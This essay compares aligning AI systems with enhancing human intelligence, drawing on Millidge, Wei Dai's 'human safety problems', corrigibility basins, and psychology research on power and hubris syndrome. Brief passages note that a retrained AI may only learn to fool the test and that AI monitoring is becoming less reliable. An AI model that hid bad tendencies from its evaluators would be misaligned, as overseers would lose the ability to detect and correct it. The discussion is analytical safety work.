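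Millidge is right that developers can shape an AI's experience far more than parents can shape a child's, but whether that makes the AI safer depends on the developers' motives and on whether they know what to teach. Whoever trains a widely used AI has enormous influence over its values, while enhanced children would grow up in many different families, schools and countries. In the reply to Millidge, this is an advantage of enhancement, since no single organisation would control the people it produced. A child who can see through propaganda is also harder to indoctrinate, whether with good values or bad ones.

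### Pausing, editing and copying

Millidge's other three contrasts come from AI being software. Engineers can stop an AI, return it to an earlier saved version, or run several copies from the same point under different conditions. If they find a bad tendency, they can try to trace it to particular parts of the network and change them, or train against the behaviour until it stops. Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state of mind, and the closest equivalent to direct training would be artificially stimulating the brain's reward system, which Millidge expects would be much cruder. He also notes that society has no humane equivalent of deleting a dangerous AI.

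Any AI that runs on a computer has these advantages, so they don't depend on how AI worked in 2025. An uploaded human mind would have them too, so they are an argument against enhancing biological people, not against human minds as such. They also depend on overseers noticing that something is wrong. Millidge concedes that when a bad behaviour disappears after retraining, the AI may only have learned to fool the test. Restoring an earlier version of an AI also doesn't undo what the later version did.

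Millidge says an AI company has to align only one system, because it can then run as many identical copies as it likes. Each enhanced human would have to turn out well separately. Cloning and similar upbringings would reduce the differences between people, but he suspects that chance in brain development would always leave some.

One commenter on the reply to Millidge thinks it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, though 10% would be too many, because the others could deal with them and even the psychopaths would want somebody to solve AI alignment. At Millidge's rate of production, 1% would be a hundred thousand psychopaths every year, alongside 9.9 million other people of similar ability who would be far better placed to restrain them than we would be. The same commenter says he would happily hand over the future to about ten clones of himself, enhanced by two to four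 standard deviations. He would give each clone different DNA edits, so that any unintended effect on character would not appear in all of them.

Millidge treats variation among humans as a defect, while the commenter treats it as a safeguard. Which of them is right depends on how reliably people can detect a bad motive. If testers can be almost certain that an AI is aligned, they can make a million aligned copies, but any flaw they miss will be in every copy. The commenter adds that one careless project could copy or alter its AI and ruin things for everyone, however careful its rivals were. Monitoring of AI has become less reliable since Millidge wrote, which makes exact copying look less like an advantage.

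### Values carried in language

Millidge concludes that if we can't align AI systems that we can stop, edit, copy and monitor, then we have no hope of aligning people. This follows only if people and AI systems need about the same amount of correction. Supporters of enhancement think people need much less because they start out with human values, so Millidge has to show that being human gives no special access to those values.

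Millidge argues that the morals we would most like a powerful mind to have are mainly cultural, though innate feelings contribute something. Societies developed ideals of selflessness and cooperation because people who live together need them, and those ideals often oppose what individuals want for themselves. People teach these ideals to each other mostly through language, so a language model can learn them the same way. Millidge thinks existing models already understand contemporary morality well and can apply it to moderately new cases. He adds that human values have changed so much over the centuries that being human clearly does not determine them.

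He worked out part of this view earlier, in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which describes people reasoning about what matters largely in words, with each thought prompting the next. Culture and personal history mostly determine how their moral concepts relate to one another, and the brain's reward system, which responds to more basic rewards, helps determine which concepts feel good or bad.

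The role of the reward system is awkward for his later argument. A model that has learned how moral concepts fit together can describe what people value but may not share those values, just as a historian can explain what a medieval knight thought honourable without feeling bound by it. Developers try to supply the missing commitment through training, but alignment researchers have not settled whether this works. A child learns its culture's morals with emotions that already respond to other people, and *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* points to stages in human evolution that made us kinder to unrelated strangers. It adds that even if minds are mostly made of culture, changing both how a mind learns and the conditions it learns in is a very large step.

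If Millidge is right about culture, an enhanced child and an AI can learn the same morals from the same language. His argument would then remove an advantage that supporters claim for enhanced people without giving one to AI. To prefer AI, he must also claim that human selfishness is more dangerous than whatever motives an AI gets from training. He has good evidence that people are selfish, but nobody yet has good evidence about what those motives would be.

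### The decades in between

Millidge grants enhancement one advantage, that it would come late. Researchers would have decades to learn how brains work, how genes and upbringing shape character, and what "good values" ought to mean. The birth of the first enhanced children would also warn society, which would have 10 to 20 years to prepare for their adulthood and watch how they behaved.

According to the reply, he undervalues this, because enhancement would also proceed slowly once it had begun. People would have more time to think about each improvement, and governments would have time to make laws. Another participant argues that there would be no sudden break between enhanced people and everyone else. Usable genetic knowledge currently covers only about 20% of what determines IQ, so parents could raise a child's likely score but not fix it, and different parents would want different amounts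 of enhancement. The cleverest people would therefore have near-equals who could follow what they were doing. This is plausible if families use clinics one at a time, but much less so if somebody spends a trillion dollars a year on ten million children at once.

The extra decades could also undermine the reason for enhancement. Overseers would need to read and edit human brains about as well as engineers can now read and edit AI. Millidge thinks that by the time neuroscience could do that, it could probably also produce uploads, or show programmers how to copy the brain's methods on an ordinary computer. He therefore expects enhanced people to arrive well before AI of similar ability only if AI progress stalls or strict regulation holds it back, which he considers unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to bring this about by halting frontier AI development.

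## The case that human values are only tested under ordinary conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced humans because people start out with decent motives, while Millidge distrusts them because people also start out with selfish ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose b-money proposal anticipated Bitcoin, raised a different doubt in two short posts in 2018. He suggested that a person's values may work tolerably well in familiar situations but lead to more or less random judgments in unfamiliar ones. If he is right, someone who had been kind and honest all their life, and had never concealed anything, could still do terrible things after a great gain in ability.

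Dai borrowed the idea from machine learning. A system that learns from one set of examples often fails when conditions change, which researchers call distribution shift. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a page of notes on the subject, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and may behave dangerously in an office. People can also search for "adversarial examples", which are inputs that fool a system. For instance, changes to a photograph too slight for anyone to notice can make a program mistake a panda for a gibbon. Dai saw no reason to think that human values lack such weaknesses, and he called the human versions "human safety problems".

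Human eyesight does have such weaknesses. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about image classifiers, cites research on "perceptual wormholes", in which scientists used a neural network to find small changes to pictures that made people see a different object. Misreading a picture is very different from abandoning a moral conviction, so this shows only that brains are not immune to such weaknesses in principle.

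Issawiki also quotes a blunter version of the idea, which compares a person to "a really badly designed AI" that nobody understands, that is confused about its own goals, and that counts as safe only because it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of situations. Dai's worry therefore applies even to a treasurer who would stay honest without an audit, because that honesty has never been tested in situations much stranger than looking after a cash box.

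### How help could corrupt people

Dai was thinking mainly of people with powerful AI systems, including systems that sincerely try to help. These systems might give users power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. They might invent pleasures that some part of the mind can't resist, as video games and social media already do in a milder way. Someone who asks for help working out what is right might get an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that searches hard for whatever a person likes best may in effect be searching for flaws in that person's values.

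Other people might exploit those flaws on purpose. Dai thinks attack is easier than defence because a manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how. Cutting off all contact would stop the manipulator, but it would also end the conversations through which people's morals improve. People with simple convictions also have an advantage. Someone who cares only about the glory of his god can have every unsettling message blocked, while someone who suspects he may be mistaken has to keep listening.

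The comparison with machine learning made Dai more pessimistic. He had thought of human faults as something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases, but he came to think that people may behave sensibly only in a small range of situations and badly in many others.

### From AI users to enhanced people

Dai says little about enhancement in these posts, and nothing hostile. He told one reader that even an aligned AI could make human safety problems worse, and might lead to a worse future than if technology had simply made people more intelligent. A participant in a later discussion with Dai describes his "plan A" as pausing AI development and enhancing human intelligence.

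The same reasoning can still count against enhancement, though this is an inference from Dai's argument and not a claim he makes there. An enhanced adult would meet new arguments, options and powers at about the same time, without needing an AI to supply them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in every thousand moral arguments a person might think of is wrong but irresistible to them. The chance of meeting a bad one is about 5% for someone who seriously considers fifty in a lifetime, and almost 100% for someone who considers ten thousand. A cleverer person would presumably see through more of them, but to keep the risk at 5% over ten thousand arguments, they would have to be fooled 200 times less often per argument.

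The inference is weak for gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, which put nobody outside the tested range. A child born through embryo selection would also grow into the ability over twenty years, among family and friends. The worry is more serious for an adult whose abilities rise within months or an upload sped up a thousandfold.

Dai proposed uploads as a way around the problem. He imagined running them in a familiar and supportive virtual world, with other people for company, where no strange situations or outside manipulators could reach them. An AI would then take as its ultimate goal whatever these "idealized humans" would conclude after long thought. He considered this impractical because it would take too much computing, so he suggested that the AI learn from ordinary people for now. In this plan, the uploads are trustworthy largely because of their surroundings. An upload put to work in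 the real world at enormous speed would have none of that protection.

One commenter doubted that people could judge well from inside a shelter. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, had defended waterboarding as a method of interrogation but changed his mind after undergoing it. Dai answered that the uploads could choose to have such experiences once they had worked out how to do so safely, whereas people in the real world often cannot choose when to face something new. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that intelligence should rise slowly, as long as the person's circumstances change slowly too.

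### Moral views and other people's approval

Dai's essay *Morality is Scary* (2021) gives a more specific reason for doubt. Dai asks what people would do if they acted on moralities that grew out of competition for status. On this view, people hold moral positions partly to win the respect of their group, and each member may gain by being a little more zealous than the next. Dai's parents lived through China's Cultural Revolution. He writes that almost everyone who kept a diary then either burned it or had it used as evidence of forbidden thoughts. Dai has since added that people tend to ignore this side of morality, because anyone who admits to holding a view for status loses status.

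An enhanced person might win approval too easily, because admirers who couldn't follow the person's reasoning would have little basis for withholding their respect. A small group of enhanced people might care mainly about impressing each other, and compete by taking positions that nobody outside the group could assess.

But "status" can explain too much. One critic of Dai complained that writers in his circle use it as a magic word to explain any behaviour after the fact. *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) offers a rival theory, that moral condemnation helps bystanders to a quarrel all choose the same side, which keeps fights from becoming too damaging. Bystanders could also do this by always backing whoever has the higher status, but then powerful people could exploit everyone else. On this account morality partly protects people from the powerful, which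 is more encouraging than Dai's picture. But that protection depends on bystanders being able to overpower any one person when they act together, and someone who could defeat all of them would have less reason to care which side they took.

A motive can outlast the conditions that produced it. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that the desire for status still drives people in societies very unlike those in which it evolved, though sometimes through odd outlets such as arguing on internet forums or playing the hero in a computer game. The essay also raises the possibility that this persistence is an illusion, since we may use the word "status" for whichever parts of the old desire survived. The example gives some hope that an enhanced person's sympathies would last, but it doesn't show whether they would stay attached to the same people.

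### Whether to trust reflection or instinct

Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among the mechanisms that keep people safe. One commenter argued the reverse, that reflection can lead to any conclusion and instincts act as a check on it. For example, someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, but still have a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong.

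Dai replied that instincts are learned from a narrow set of situations and give little guidance outside it. He imagined a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. May the player switch the game off? Does it matter whether the player saves it first, or ever intends to resume it? What if another copy of the game, with identical creatures, is running on the same machine? Few people have strong feelings about most of these cases. Leaving the game running isn't obviously safe either, because if the creatures don't matter, someone who faces many such decisions could waste enormous resources that might have done good elsewhere.

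He later accepted part of the objection and suggested that instinct and reasoning check each other, so that we feel confused when they disagree. Dai thinks this can fail because both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want, or because one can be so confident that it overrides the other. It is also unclear what a confused person should do. He offers Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases in which ordinary people overcame these defences in others.

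An AI safety researcher in the same discussion had more faith in explicit reasoning, because it has worked in environments very different from the one humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they have already seen. Dai agreed that people with enough time and friendly company might eventually reason their way to correct judgements, but thought perhaps only a small fraction would.

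The commenter's defence of instinct is more troubling for enhancement than for Dai's original argument. Most proposals would improve someone's reasoning and leave their emotions much as they were. If safety depends on a balance between the two, enhancement would shift it towards reasoning, and a person who can always find a convincing argument against their conscience may start to ignore it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would become better at noticing their own rationalisations. That would help, but enhancement would then have to improve this particular habit as well as general problem-solving.

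### Whether a roughly good mind corrects itself

A more optimistic reply is that values need not be exactly right at the start. A ball dropped anywhere in a wide bowl rolls to the bottom, and a mind that starts anywhere near good values might move towards them. Researchers call this range of starting points a basin of attraction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to corrigible AI, which accepts correction from an overseer. Such an AI would want to improve its imperfect understanding of the overseer's preferences, so small errors would shrink over time.

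*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Dai, 2022) examines Christiano's argument that an AI would converge on what its overseer wants. The overseer may want the wrong things, however. Dai distinguished mistaken moral beliefs from mistaken habits of forming them, such as refusing to hear opposing arguments, rewarding certainty, or choosing advisers who agree with you. People may also blunder because they don't yet know which experiences or changes to themselves are safe. Bad habits of forming beliefs are especially serious in an enhanced person because they disable the process meant to correct other mistakes.

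In a simple model, each round of reflection removes a fraction c of the error in someone's values and adds a fixed amount n of new error. The error then settles at n / c, whatever its starting level. If each round removes a tenth and adds one unit, the error ends up near 10 units whether it began at 5 or at 50. But if c is negative, because the person uses each round to justify what they already believe, the error grows without limit. Enhancement might raise c by improving a person's reasoning, but it would probably also raise n by exposing them to more unfamiliar situations and ideas.

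A commenter replying to Dai guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, and that a sufficiently careful mind would stay inside it. The commenter thought general principles of good reasoning are harder to get wrong than particular moral questions, and that people can check them by seeing which ones work in practice. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated, generously by his own account, that about three people were studying these questions in connection with AI, and concluded that unless this changed, we would have to be lucky enough for the basin to be wide in every direction. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, which collects posts on the subject, is still a stub.

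Even if reflection would improve most people's values, it might not improve everyone's. Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, suggests that malevolence and ideological fanaticism could survive any amount of careful thought. A sadist who reasons perfectly may only become a more consistent sadist. This matters if enhancement is open to all, because the few people whom reflection doesn't improve could be enhanced too.

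There is also the philosophical objection that if someone's values are themselves the standard, it is hard to see how that person could be wrong about them. Dai admits that he has no formal answer, but thinks it would be strange to treat random behaviour in bizarre circumstances as what a person really values. The question is less pressing for judging whether an enhanced person is aligned, because others need only be able to accept what the person does, which is easier than finding the correct values for the rest of time. Another reply to Dai similarly treats distorted values as a lesser problem so long as nobody makes them permanent, but an enhanced person who took control of the world could do so.

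### What evidence would decide the matter

If the basin is wide, people who start with different values and meet the same arguments in different orders should end up with roughly the same values. If values are fragile, the order should matter a great deal and the differences should persist. Researchers could test this with ordinary volunteers over months or years, and with uploads they could run copies of one person and change only the order. Agreement alone would not be enough because, as Dai points out, people can all become corrupted in the same direction. The participants' earlier selves, and outsiders with time to consider the reasons, would also have to find the results acceptable.

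A rougher test is whether people have recovered from moral disasters on their own. According to Dai, the Cultural Revolution ended after people grew exhausted and Mao died, and foreign armies ended Nazi rule. These cases suggest that correction often comes from outside the minds that need it. Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 is better evidence of self-correction because many powerful people profited from the trade, but the reformers spent two decades campaigning in a society where others could argue back. The most informative cases would be people who gained from doing wrong, were free to continue, and stopped because they had thought about it.

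Modestly enhanced adults would provide the most direct evidence. Those who expect a wide basin would predict small changes in these adults' values that slow down as they adjust. On the fragile view, some would seem unchanged for years and then change abruptly after encountering a new idea or gaining a new power. Observers could tell these patterns apart only within the range of abilities and circumstances the adults had reached. A good record at one level would be a reason to try the next small step, but a much weaker reason to expect the same after a large one.

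## Does power corrupt? What experiments show

A sudden gain in power is one of the changes that might unsettle an enhanced person's values, and psychologists can produce a mild version of it in a laboratory. Their experiments bear on three explanations of why powerful people so often seem to behave badly. Power may make people worse (corruption), attract people who were already worse (selection), or free people to do what they already wanted to do (revelation). If selection is the main cause, sponsors could avoid most of the trouble by choosing carefully whom to enhance. Careful choice would help much less against corruption, because the person would change after being chosen. If revelation is the main cause, sponsors would have to look for a trait that people have little chance to show in ordinary life.

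### A theory of loosened inhibition

Most of this research tests a theory set out in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003), which defines power as the capacity to change other people's situation by giving or withholding resources, or by punishing them. Status, by contrast, is the respect that others grant. A brilliant scientist can have high status and hardly any power. Greater intelligence would give an enhanced person power only to the extent that it let them control things that others need or fear.

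According to the theory, powerful people have more rewards within reach and meet less interference. This activates what psychologists call approach, in which people feel good, attend to possible rewards, think quickly and automatically, and readily act without holding back. People with little power face more threats, punishment and social constraint, which activate inhibition. They feel worse, watch for danger, think more deliberately and pay closer attention to what others want.

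On this account, bad conduct doesn't require malice. A manager who sees something he wants is more likely to take it if he has stopped noticing who might object. He may also be quicker to help a stranger or speak up against a foolish plan, since his good impulses are less restrained too. The theory also implies that if people attend to others' interests partly because others can hurt them, some of their consideration should fade once nobody can.

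### Power for an hour

The most common way to make participants feel powerful is a writing exercise that researchers trace to Galinsky (2003), *From power to action*. Half the participants describe a time when they had power over someone, and the other half describe a time when someone had power over them. Galinsky assumed that nearly everyone has experienced power and that the experience has "metamorphic effects". The exercise does change how people feel. In an experiment with 178 British workers, those who recalled having power rated their sense of control at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, against 2.7 for the others. But the exercise gave them no actual power over anyone, and the experiences they recalled could have ranged from running a department to looking after a younger brother.

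Experiments that assign roles come closer to a real job. In a typical version, the experimenter tells two students that a questionnaire has shown which should manage an art gallery and which should assist, but the choice is random. The manager picks the assistant's task, and the manager's evaluation determines how large a voucher the assistant can win. The manager has real control, but only until the session ends, and the experimenter outranks both students.

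Economic games give a participant real control over someone else's pay. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. But the sum is usually small, and the recipient is a stranger who will never be able to reward or punish the dictator.

All three methods assign power at random, which rules out selection, the possibility that people who gain power were already different. But the power is brief and trivial. Participants don't spend years among subordinates who flatter them, or fear prosecution after stepping down. Surveys of workplace supervisors cover lasting power, but they can't easily show whether the job changed the supervisors or they were always like that.

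### The pooled evidence

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey, Shanklin, Colquitt and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the theory. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect, and it combined 1,712 effects from 813 separate samples with 269,534 participants. The theory held up well. Power was more strongly linked to approach than to reduced inhibition, and it influenced behaviour mainly through people's feelings and less through their attention and thinking.

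In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens what is already there. Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risky decisions and commit sexual harassment. He concludes that companies should choose the right people or train them before promoting them. These averages do not fully support the comparison, because helping and aggression could both increase if power magnifies each person's character or if it makes everybody more active in every way. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure people's character before giving them power.

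Another meta-analysis, *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024), covered 154 papers and 261 effects. It sorted behaviour into four groups and reported each group's correlation with power, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Kind of behaviour | Correlation with power |
|---|---|
| Speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge | 0.21 |
| Competing, dishonesty, aggression, serving oneself | 0.19 |
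| Helping, altruism | −0.07 |
| Silence, withdrawal, compliance | −0.24 |

The figure for helping could easily be due to chance. The others are probably real but small. If power and bad behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means about 56 of every 100 people with above-average power would be above average in bad behaviour, compared with 44 of every 100 with below-average power.

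A small average effect can still make extreme cases much more common. When half of a group has power and half does not, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two halves. If power caused that gap and moved everyone equally, the proportion of people more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 220. For someone worried about a single enhanced tyrant, that increase matters more than the change in the average.

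Wei and Jiao also found that feeling powerful predicts behaviour much better than holding a powerful position. The feeling accounted for 89% of what the two together explained about approach behaviour. Part of this gap may come from the method, since people who describe themselves as influential on one questionnaire may also describe themselves as assertive on the next. Still, the finding suggests that an enhanced person who had not yet realised how much they could do might behave much as before.

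Status, or being respected by others, seems to work differently from power. Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples from 95 articles and found that power goes with more unethical behaviour and status with less, partly because of differences in moral cognition, or how people think about right and wrong. This would be reassuring if enhanced researchers became admired without gaining control of anything. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) seems to conflict with this finding. It looked only at kind acts that could not improve the helper's own standing. Both results may hold, because people who rarely cheat are not necessarily generous.

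The evidence on helping is the most mixed. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 effects of momentary power and found no overall effect. The gap between powerful and powerless participants was −0.03 standard deviations in published studies and −0.16 in unpublished ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. The method of producing power made no clear difference, with a gap of −0.03 for recalled or imagined experiences and −0.10 for assigned roles. But single effects ranged from −2.20 to 1.89, so the near-zero average may include many large effects in opposite directions.

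The effect of power seemed to depend on whether others could see the help. When they could, powerful participants gave more, by 0.75 standard deviations across ten effects. When nobody could, they gave less, by 0.37 across thirteen, though that result might be due to chance. Critics of enhancement fear people who are generous only when others are watching.

The data behind this contrast are shakier than the averages suggest. In Zhu and colleagues' list of individual effects, five of the thirteen unobserved effects are printed as negative, but their confidence intervals are centred on the same numbers with a plus sign. If the intervals are right and the signs wrong, the simple average of the thirteen moves from about −0.4 to about +0.1. Among the ten observed effects, two pairs have identical group sizes and proportions of women, so these four effects seem to come from only two experiments,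 each listed once as unpublished and once as published. The contrast is worth testing again, and experiments on anonymity do so more directly, but it is weak evidence by itself.

### Whether power or personality does the work

In five studies with 1,366 participants, researchers tried to separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it. They measured dominance, a forceful and assertive way of dealing with people, by asking participants whether others tend to let them have their way. They also measured prestige, participants' sense that others respect them and value their expertise.

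Each study gave people a chance to cheat or asked them about rule-breaking. Students rolled a die in private and got raffle tickets based on the number they reported. Working adults rolled a virtual die that the researchers had fixed to total 12, and qualified for a well-paid follow-up task if they claimed at least 14. Sixty-three of the 179 adults lied. Other participants reported how many of six puzzles they had solved, though only three had solutions. In the last study, 664 people said how often they had broken Covid-19 lockdown rules.

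Dominant people were more dishonest in all five studies, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.26. Prestige had no reliable link with dishonesty, and the correlations for power ranged from −0.15 to 0.17 across the studies. Supervisors cheated more with the virtual die and broke more lockdown rules, but they were also more dominant than other workers. After the researchers controlled for dominance, power was no longer a statistically significant predictor of either outcome. They concluded that if power seems to corrupt, this is mostly because dominant people rise to the top.

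That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. When the researchers added dominance and prestige, the coefficient for power fell from 0.36 to 0.30 in the die study and from 0.12 to 0.10 in the lockdown study, so more than four-fifths of the original association remained in both. The association was no longer quite statistically significant by the usual cut-off, but that is weak evidence that it was never due to power. Dominance may still be the better predictor, but these two surveys do little to rule out an effect of power as well.

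The experiments with randomly assigned power are better evidence against simple corruption. Among the 178 workers, those who recalled having power cheated about as much as those who recalled lacking it. Students who became managers were, if anything, less willing than their assistants to excuse cheating. The researchers suspected that a respected role with duties had made the managers feel responsible, but they did not test this. The most anyone could gain by lying about the puzzles was about thirty pence, and few people would damage their self-image for so little.

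In another pair of experiments, participants wrote down either favourable or unfavourable thoughts about cheating before the researchers made them feel powerful or powerless. One experiment measured intentions to cheat on a partner, and the other measured overstating one's performance for money. In both, power increased cheating among those who had begun with favourable thoughts and reduced it among those who had begun with unfavourable ones. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking.

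Earlier work by Serena Chen and colleagues found something similar with lasting traits. Students who kept careful account of what others owed them used power selfishly, while those inclined to care for others did not. Because of results like these, *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2013) describes the effects of power as not always predictably negative, since power can change its holders and can also free them to express themselves. The experiment with prepared thoughts makes the idea that power reveals character less reassuring. If a passing thought can decide which way power pushes someone, power may bring out whatever the person happened to have in mind, which is a poor guide to what they will do next year.

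The whole literature also deserves some skepticism. A statistical check of 286 results from 99 articles on dishonesty suggested that few would replicate, and that many studies with disappointing results had probably never been published. In 11 of the 61 articles that reported several results, the results were too consistent to be plausible. Pooling studies into larger samples doesn't fix this, because a meta-analysis of selectively published studies has the same bias.

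### Differences between cultures

Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) found that the link between power and corruption depends greatly on culture. In four studies with 447 participants and a meta-analysis, holding power went with more corruption among people with individualist values and less among people with collectivist values, who put more weight on obligations to their group. The studies measured attitudes to corruption as well as actual abuse of discretion and bribe-taking, and one compared people in Britain with people in China.

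The meta-analyses suggest a different pattern. Zhang and Wei found that the link from power to unethical behaviour through moral cognition is stronger where people readily accept inequality of power, and Wei and Jiao found the same for the link between feeling powerful and approach behaviour in general. China scores high on acceptance of inequality and is also the usual example of a collectivist country, so the two lines of work seem to lead to opposite predictions about it. Perhaps a sense of obligation restrains powerful people while other people's deference encourages them, and the balance varies by setting.

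Either way, upbringing could matter, which gives some support to the hope that good families and institutions would shape enhanced children. But obligations to a group protect only its members. A collectivist official who would never steal from his ministry might feel no such obligation to foreigners, and an enhanced person might come to see only other enhanced people as their group.

### Followers and testosterone

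The best laboratory evidence that power itself corrupts comes from a game that Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published in 2015. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid, and could raise their own earnings while shrinking the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had both more power and higher natural testosterone were the most corrupt. People who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them as the game went on.

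*On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) lists the link with testosterone among many signs that power changes the body and brain as well as behaviour. It also cites a study in which holding an expansive posture for a few minutes raised testosterone and lowered the stress hormone cortisol. But a larger replication in 2015 found that the posture made people feel more powerful without changing their hormones.

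Direct tests of testosterone have been disappointing too. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men either a placebo or a nasal gel that raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%, without the men or the experimenters knowing which. The men then played games that measured generosity, trust, fairness, risk-taking and willingness to compete. The results supported none of the nine main predictions. In the dictator game, where each man could share $10 with someone else, the testosterone group gave 4 cents less on average, with an uncertainty range from 30 cents less to 22 cents more. Earlier studies that reported effects had between 24 and 118 participants.

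Single-dose experiments reveal little about the effects of someone's usual testosterone level, which is what had mattered in the leadership game. Massaccesi, Johnson-Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, measured the testosterone accumulated over three months in the hair of 1,002 young adults. People with more testosterone were slightly less trusting and described themselves as slightly more aggressive, but both links were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as hair colour, contraception and drug use. Testosterone was not linked to how much people shared, contributed or returned.

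Neither large study repeated the leadership game, so testosterone could still matter when someone has several followers and a way to exploit them. But establishing a combined effect takes a large sample, and 240 people is not large. The finding about honesty also needs replication, and this matters more than replicating the hormone finding. It is one of the few results to suggest that power made initially decent people worse, and Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on people who start out decent.

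### From the laboratory to a superhuman gain

Nobody has data on power far outside the ordinary range, so extrapolating from these numbers is speculative. If the relationship stayed linear, a correlation of 0.19 would imply that a person whose power rose by ten standard deviations would rise by 1.9 standard deviations in bad behaviour, from the middle of the population to about the 97th percentile. But the line might flatten, because someone who already has everything has less to gain by cheating, or steepen once nobody can retaliate. The calculation also treats a mixture of causes as a single effect of power.

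The results apply best to modestly enhanced people. People somewhat cleverer than von Neumann who worked in an institution would have roles, colleagues and limited authority, much like the participants who became managers. Those experiments give no sign that such people would quickly turn bad, and suggest that a respected role with clear duties might help. Yudkowsky and Soares's third condition, a well-designed institution, fits this evidence better than their first, choosing altruistic people.

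Screening candidates for traits like dominance would help sponsors only a little. With a correlation of 0.2 between dominance and dishonesty, rejecting the more dominant half would still leave about 44% of those accepted more dishonest than the median candidate, compared with 50% under random selection. Long records of good conduct would presumably be more informative than a questionnaire.

These experiments are hard to apply to higher levels of enhancement because power has two sides. *Actor and Partner Power Are Distinct and Have Differential Effects*, by Maner and colleagues, distinguishes how much someone can influence other people from how much those people can influence them. Considerate behaviour is associated with the other party's power. A supervisor has more influence than his staff, but he still needs them to turn up and has a boss of his own. A human-derived superintelligence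 might need nobody. No experiment has completely removed other people's power over a participant, since even the dictator in a dictator game goes home afterwards to people who matter to him.

If power makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking, as the experiments with prepared thoughts suggest, it could also remove the confusion that Dai counted as a safeguard without resolving the conflict between instinct and reasoning that caused it. An enhanced person would then be most certain of their conclusions when acting on them could do the most damage, though the same confidence would also strengthen a firm conviction that using other people is wrong.

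How long someone holds power may matter as much as how much power they have. Participants in the lab usually hold power for less than an hour, while real officeholders keep it for years, so nearly all of these experiments would miss any slow deterioration. A sped-up upload could live through ten years in power in a few days, so any effects of long tenure could set in before anyone outside had time to notice.

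## Leaders in office: hubris syndrome, and whether power changes people or reveals them

David Owen, a neurologist who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson studied the US presidents and UK prime ministers of the previous hundred years for signs that years in power had changed them. In 2009 they proposed in the journal *Brain* that great power can cause a personality disorder in its holder, which they named hubris syndrome. They thought it most likely when power comes with overwhelming success, lasts for years and meets few constraints. A human-derived superintelligence would meet all three conditions more fully than any prime minister has.

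### Fourteen signs and five diagnoses

The full list of 14 signs of hubris syndrome accompanies Bushnell (2014), *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen*. Nine match criteria for personality disorders that American psychiatrists already recognised, and Owen and Davidson considered the other five unique to the syndrome.

| Existing diagnosis | Signs |
|---|---|
| Narcissistic personality disorder | Treating the world as an arena for power and glory; acting in order to look good; excessive concern with image; messianic talk about one's own work; excessive trust in one's own judgement and contempt for advice; a sense of near-omnipotence; feeling answerable only to history or God |
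| Antisocial personality disorder | Losing contact with reality, often while growing isolated |
| Histrionic personality disorder | Incompetence that comes from being too confident to bother with details |
| None | Treating one's own interests as identical to those of the nation or organisation; speaking in the third person or using the royal "we"; certainty that history or God will vindicate one; restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness; letting a sense of moral rightness override practicality, cost and results |

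A leader qualifies with three signs, at least one of them from the last row. The signs must develop after the person gains power, and an existing mental illness rules out the diagnosis.

Owen (2008), in *Hubris syndrome*, diagnosed four leaders: David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. The 2009 paper added Neville Chamberlain. Owen and Davidson cleared Clement Attlee, Harold Macmillan and John Major, among others, according to Jarrett (2009), in *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?*

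In a lecture, Owen (2010) said that Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had several signs of hubris syndrome but did not develop it, and he credited people close to them who dared to object. Roosevelt's adviser Louis Howe would call him a damned fool to his face. Howe died in April 1936, and the following February Roosevelt announced a plan to add six judges to the Supreme Court, which the Senate rejected by 70 votes to 20. In the summer of 1940, Churchill's wife wrote to warn him that his contempt would soon stop people from bringing him ideas. Owen chose these stories with hindsight and would not have noticed leaders who kept behaving sensibly after losing a frank adviser. The stories still make it plausible that the effect of power depends on the people around the leader.

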